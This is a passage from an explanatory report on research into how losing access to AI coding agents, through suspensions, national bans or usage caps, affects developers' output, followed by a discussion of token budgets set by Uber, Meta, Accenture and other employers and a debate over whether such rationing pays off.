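| People | 297 affected, 8,908 for comparison | More than 36,000 in Italy and three other countries | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal |
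| Result | Share of pull requests merged within a week 1.4 points lower without it; not significant | No significant overall change in output | Output 6.4% lower |

Hua's study is the only one of the three with 2026 tools. In the three days when Fable 5 was available, the 297 developers named it in 82% of their Claude-labelled pull requests. During the suspension the share was under 1%, and most switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real programming problems. The 95% interval for the effect of having Fable 5 ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Across all their work, the developers opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua had no reliable comparison group for that count, so it shows only that output did not obviously collapse.

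A usage limit can push people onto a weaker model in the same way, and this result suggests that the loss is small on everyday work. But the developers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too little time to start relying on it for jobs that other models couldn't do. When it returned, only 27% of their labelled pull requests named it. The merge rate also had little room to move, because more than 90% of their pull requests were already merged within a week. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge mostly shows that the developer thought the work was done.

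Five ordinary model upgrades gave a similar result. After switching, the share of their pull requests that developers merged fell by 0.9 percentage points, which was not significant. Across six upgrades, the number of pull requests merged per week rose by 2.4% relative to developers who hadn't switched, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

METR's pilot, by contrast, found that people with Fable 5 reached the same result 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 4.8, and METR timed one demanding research task, while Hua looked at whatever developers were doing. Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents work that older models could handle. If so, a limit that forces a switch to a weaker model has little effect on a typical day but a much larger one on a hard job, and large tasks are more likely to contain hard parts.

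Italy's ban on ChatGPT was an earlier test of losing a tool altogether, but an imperfect one, because developers could still use Copilot and interest in ways around the ban jumped within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change in how likely developers were to do productive work on a given day, but developers were about a third less likely to close an issue (resolve a reported bug or request). Less experienced users became slightly more active, which might mean that ChatGPT had been wasting their time. However, the study counted anyone who created a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, even an engineer with twenty years of practice.

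Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short, since software work runs in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They tracked activity from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. The 6.4% fall they found is in the combined count of new repositories, commits and pull requests. In their data, the least experienced developers benefited most from ChatGPT, the opposite of the earlier finding.

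The 6.4% is an average over everyone active on GitHub, including people who never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of those active had used it, the loss among users would have been about 26%. Nobody knows what share used it, so the ban's effect on users could have been anywhere from slight to large. ChatGPT was also a chatbot from which developers pasted code by hand. A developer who now leaves an agent running for hours would probably lose more without it.

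del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, in their review of research up to 2025, found that natural experiments generally show smaller gains than randomised trials. That could mean that trials exaggerate, or that people who suddenly lose a tool find substitutes quickly. Subscribers who reach a limit can find substitutes too, so the second reading may apply to them as well.

Outages would be another good test, because they interrupt everyone's work without warning. But researchers have studied people's experience of losing access more than their output. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models. The researchers found gaps in their work, which shows that the workers had come to rely on the tools, but not how much less they produced without them.

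The effects of withdrawing licences are even less well documented. The American Bazaar, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft had been scaling back access to Claude Code for many employees. Microsoft is the company best placed to measure the effect, since its researchers had already estimated what engineers gained when they adopted the agents. They could apply the same analysis to engineers who lose access, but no such result has appeared.

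No known study isolates the effect of subscription limits on developers' output. OpenAI made one possible when it dropped and later restored Codex's five-hour limit in summer 2026. A researcher with access to account records could compare the output of subscribers who often reached the limit before it was dropped with that of subscribers who never did. If the limit matters, the first group's output should have risen relative to the second's while the limit was off and fallen back afterwards. OpenAI holds the usage records, and an outsider can't tell from a public pull request which plan was used to produce it.

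The evidence so far suggests that usage limits explain little of the gap for a typical developer. They may explain much of it for the few people who run many agents or very long jobs, who are also the hardest to study.

### What followed when employers set caps

Large employers have had their own reasons to ration use, as many had budgeted for a modest software subscription and were then billed by the token. Uber's 2026 AI budget ran out in four months, which Willison found unsurprising because the company would have set it in 2025, before anyone could predict how popular agents would become.

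Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, which a spokesperson confirmed on 2 June. An employee who reaches the cap on Claude Code can still spend $1,500 on Cursor. At Opus 5.5's list prices, $1,500 would pay for about 160 of the hundred-step jobs described earlier. At the company with no token limit, the average developer spent $856 on Claude Code in April, so Uber's cap would probably stop only its heaviest users.

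By August, Uber had lowered its cost per token by improving its caching, changing the default model settings and testing newer models for efficiency, according to Rogelberg. Naga, its chief technology officer, said the fall in costs was not because Uber had "restricted access". That is hard to reconcile with the cap, unless the cap affects very few people. Uber's experience shows that a company can make tokens cheaper. It doesn't show how rationing affects output, because Uber has published nothing on whether its engineers produced more or less after the cap.

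Meta's plans go further. In June 2026 it told about 6,000 employees that it was building a system to track AI spending in real time, set budgets and limit token use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information. The Decoder's *Meta shifts from tokenmaxxing to token managing* added that Meta expected its internal AI use alone to cost billions in 2026, and that individuals and teams had been unable to see or control how much they used. The budgets and allocations are due in 2027, so there are no results yet.

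Meta also limits some engineers' use of Claude Code and Codex, mostly for reasons other than cost, so a larger budget might not lift the limits. Mann reported in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* that the company did not want its staff to rely too much on rivals' tools while building replacements for them. The distillation in the title means training one model on another's output.

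Other companies have cut back in different ways. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, listed Walmart and AT&T among the companies limiting use by June, and AT&T had restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*, which drew on leaks from companies including Amazon, Adobe, Atlassian and Citi, reported that Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude, that some companies had switched off certain models, and that at least one company's AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. Microsoft followed in August, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* described it as one of the last major companies to rein in spending.

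*Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported that the consulting firm had announced internally that, from 1 October, it would pay centrally for only $29 of Claude use per person per month. Employees on the general plan would have to find a project to pay for anything more. Some had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month, and one said that their access had been revoked. Accenture later said it was incorrect to report that it had put a firm limit on employees' access to AI tools.

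Both accounts can be true. As Cox describes it, the announcement moves the cost to projects instead of forbidding the use, so the headline's "only $29" is too strong. But an employee who can't get a project to cover the cost does face a cap, and at list prices $29 buys about three of those hundred-step jobs. Employees on the premium plan get $250 of usage a week, about $1,080 a month, which would cover even the heavy users Cox quotes. Cox saw complaints about the change but no figures on how it affected anyone's work.

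Most of these employer caps date from spring 2026 or later, after METR's early-2025 trial, the field experiments with Copilot and the Stanford data. They can't explain a gap that researchers had already measured, but they could widen it from now on.

### Sensible rationing or false economy?

Willison thinks Uber's $1,500 cap is a rational response to overspending, and much more sensible than leaderboards that reward people for using tokens. Two tools at the cap would cost $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package of an Uber software engineer in the United States. If AI made such an engineer 11% more useful, the company would roughly break even. It is harder to judge what the last few hundred dollars under a cap buy, but most studies find that the return falls steeply as use rises.

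*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* compared program-repair runs under a tight token cap, enough for about two attempts, with runs under a very high safety ceiling. The experiment shows that performance can fall steeply under a tight cap.

| | Tight cap | High ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that solved the task | 53.5% | 73.5% |
| Average tokens per run | 630 | 10,088 |
| Tokens per solved task | 1,179 | 13,720 |

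The tight cap cut solved tasks by more than a quarter but token use by 94%. Raising it to the high ceiling used about 47,000 more tokens for each additional task solved, 40 times the average per solved task under the tight cap. A quarter of the runs without the tight cap still hit the high ceiling, and those runs probably used most of the tokens. A manager who sees only the total bill would benefit from stopping such runs early.

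But the experiment used small open models on short programs. On a large task, a cap that ends the run halfway may leave nothing usable and waste the tokens already spent. A subscription limit does less harm, because the agent can usually continue after the reset. An unsolved task also costs a company money if a developer then spends two hours on it.

Robert Cohen, who runs a company called AI Economics, and Joe Mohen, who chairs a robotics firm, argue against rationing tokens in *Our AI agent experience* (2026). They say a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter, but not from falling behind. They think employers should compare what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI, instead of asking how many tokens each person may have. One of their portfolio companies was quoted $60,000 for a new website. Three employees who had never built one used agents to do it in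 three days, for a few hundred dollars of tokens.

The example supports their question better than their conclusion. It leaves out nine days of staff time, and a quote doesn't prove what the work would have cost. A few hundred dollars is also well within Uber's cap, so a cap of that size would not have prevented the website. Accenture's $29 cap would have, unless somebody agreed to charge the rest to a project. The two sides disagree less about whether to have a limit than about how low it can go before it blocks work that is clearly worth doing.

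They also disagree about who the heavy users are. Cohen and Mohen cite July guidance from Accenture, which found that in nearly every deployment it examined, fewer than 10% of users and workflows accounted for the vast majority of the cost. If those users mostly leave stuck agents running, a cap saves money with little loss of useful work. If they have learned to hand over large tasks, a cap restricts the employees who could teach their colleagues the most. One of the Accenture employees Cox quotes spent $500 to $1,000 a month building a tool for several clients.

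Caps also take time to administer. Accenture wrote that some of its environments receive hundreds of requests a day to lift individual limits. If 300 requests a day each took 20 minutes to handle, they would use 100 hours of work. Charging tokens to projects avoids some of that work and makes a person decide whether a job is worth its cost. But Cohen and Mohen note that more than 65% of Accenture's bookings are fixed-price contracts, where extra tokens come out of its own margin. This gives its project managers a reason to refuse even sensible requests.

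Falling token prices may not let companies drop their usage caps soon. Rogelberg cites a brief from the consulting firm Bain, which found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450%. Together, these figures imply that spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

It is plausible that rationing stops people from learning to use AI on large tasks, but this is mostly untested. At the company with no token limit, gains were still growing after nine months, although better models may explain part of that. In the nearest measurement of learning under restricted access, Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian developers started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages when they lost ChatGPT. Picking up a language with a chatbot's help is a different skill from planning a week of work for several agents.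 A low cap could still do similar harm, because developers who have never been allowed to run a large job can't learn by trying which large jobs an agent can finish.
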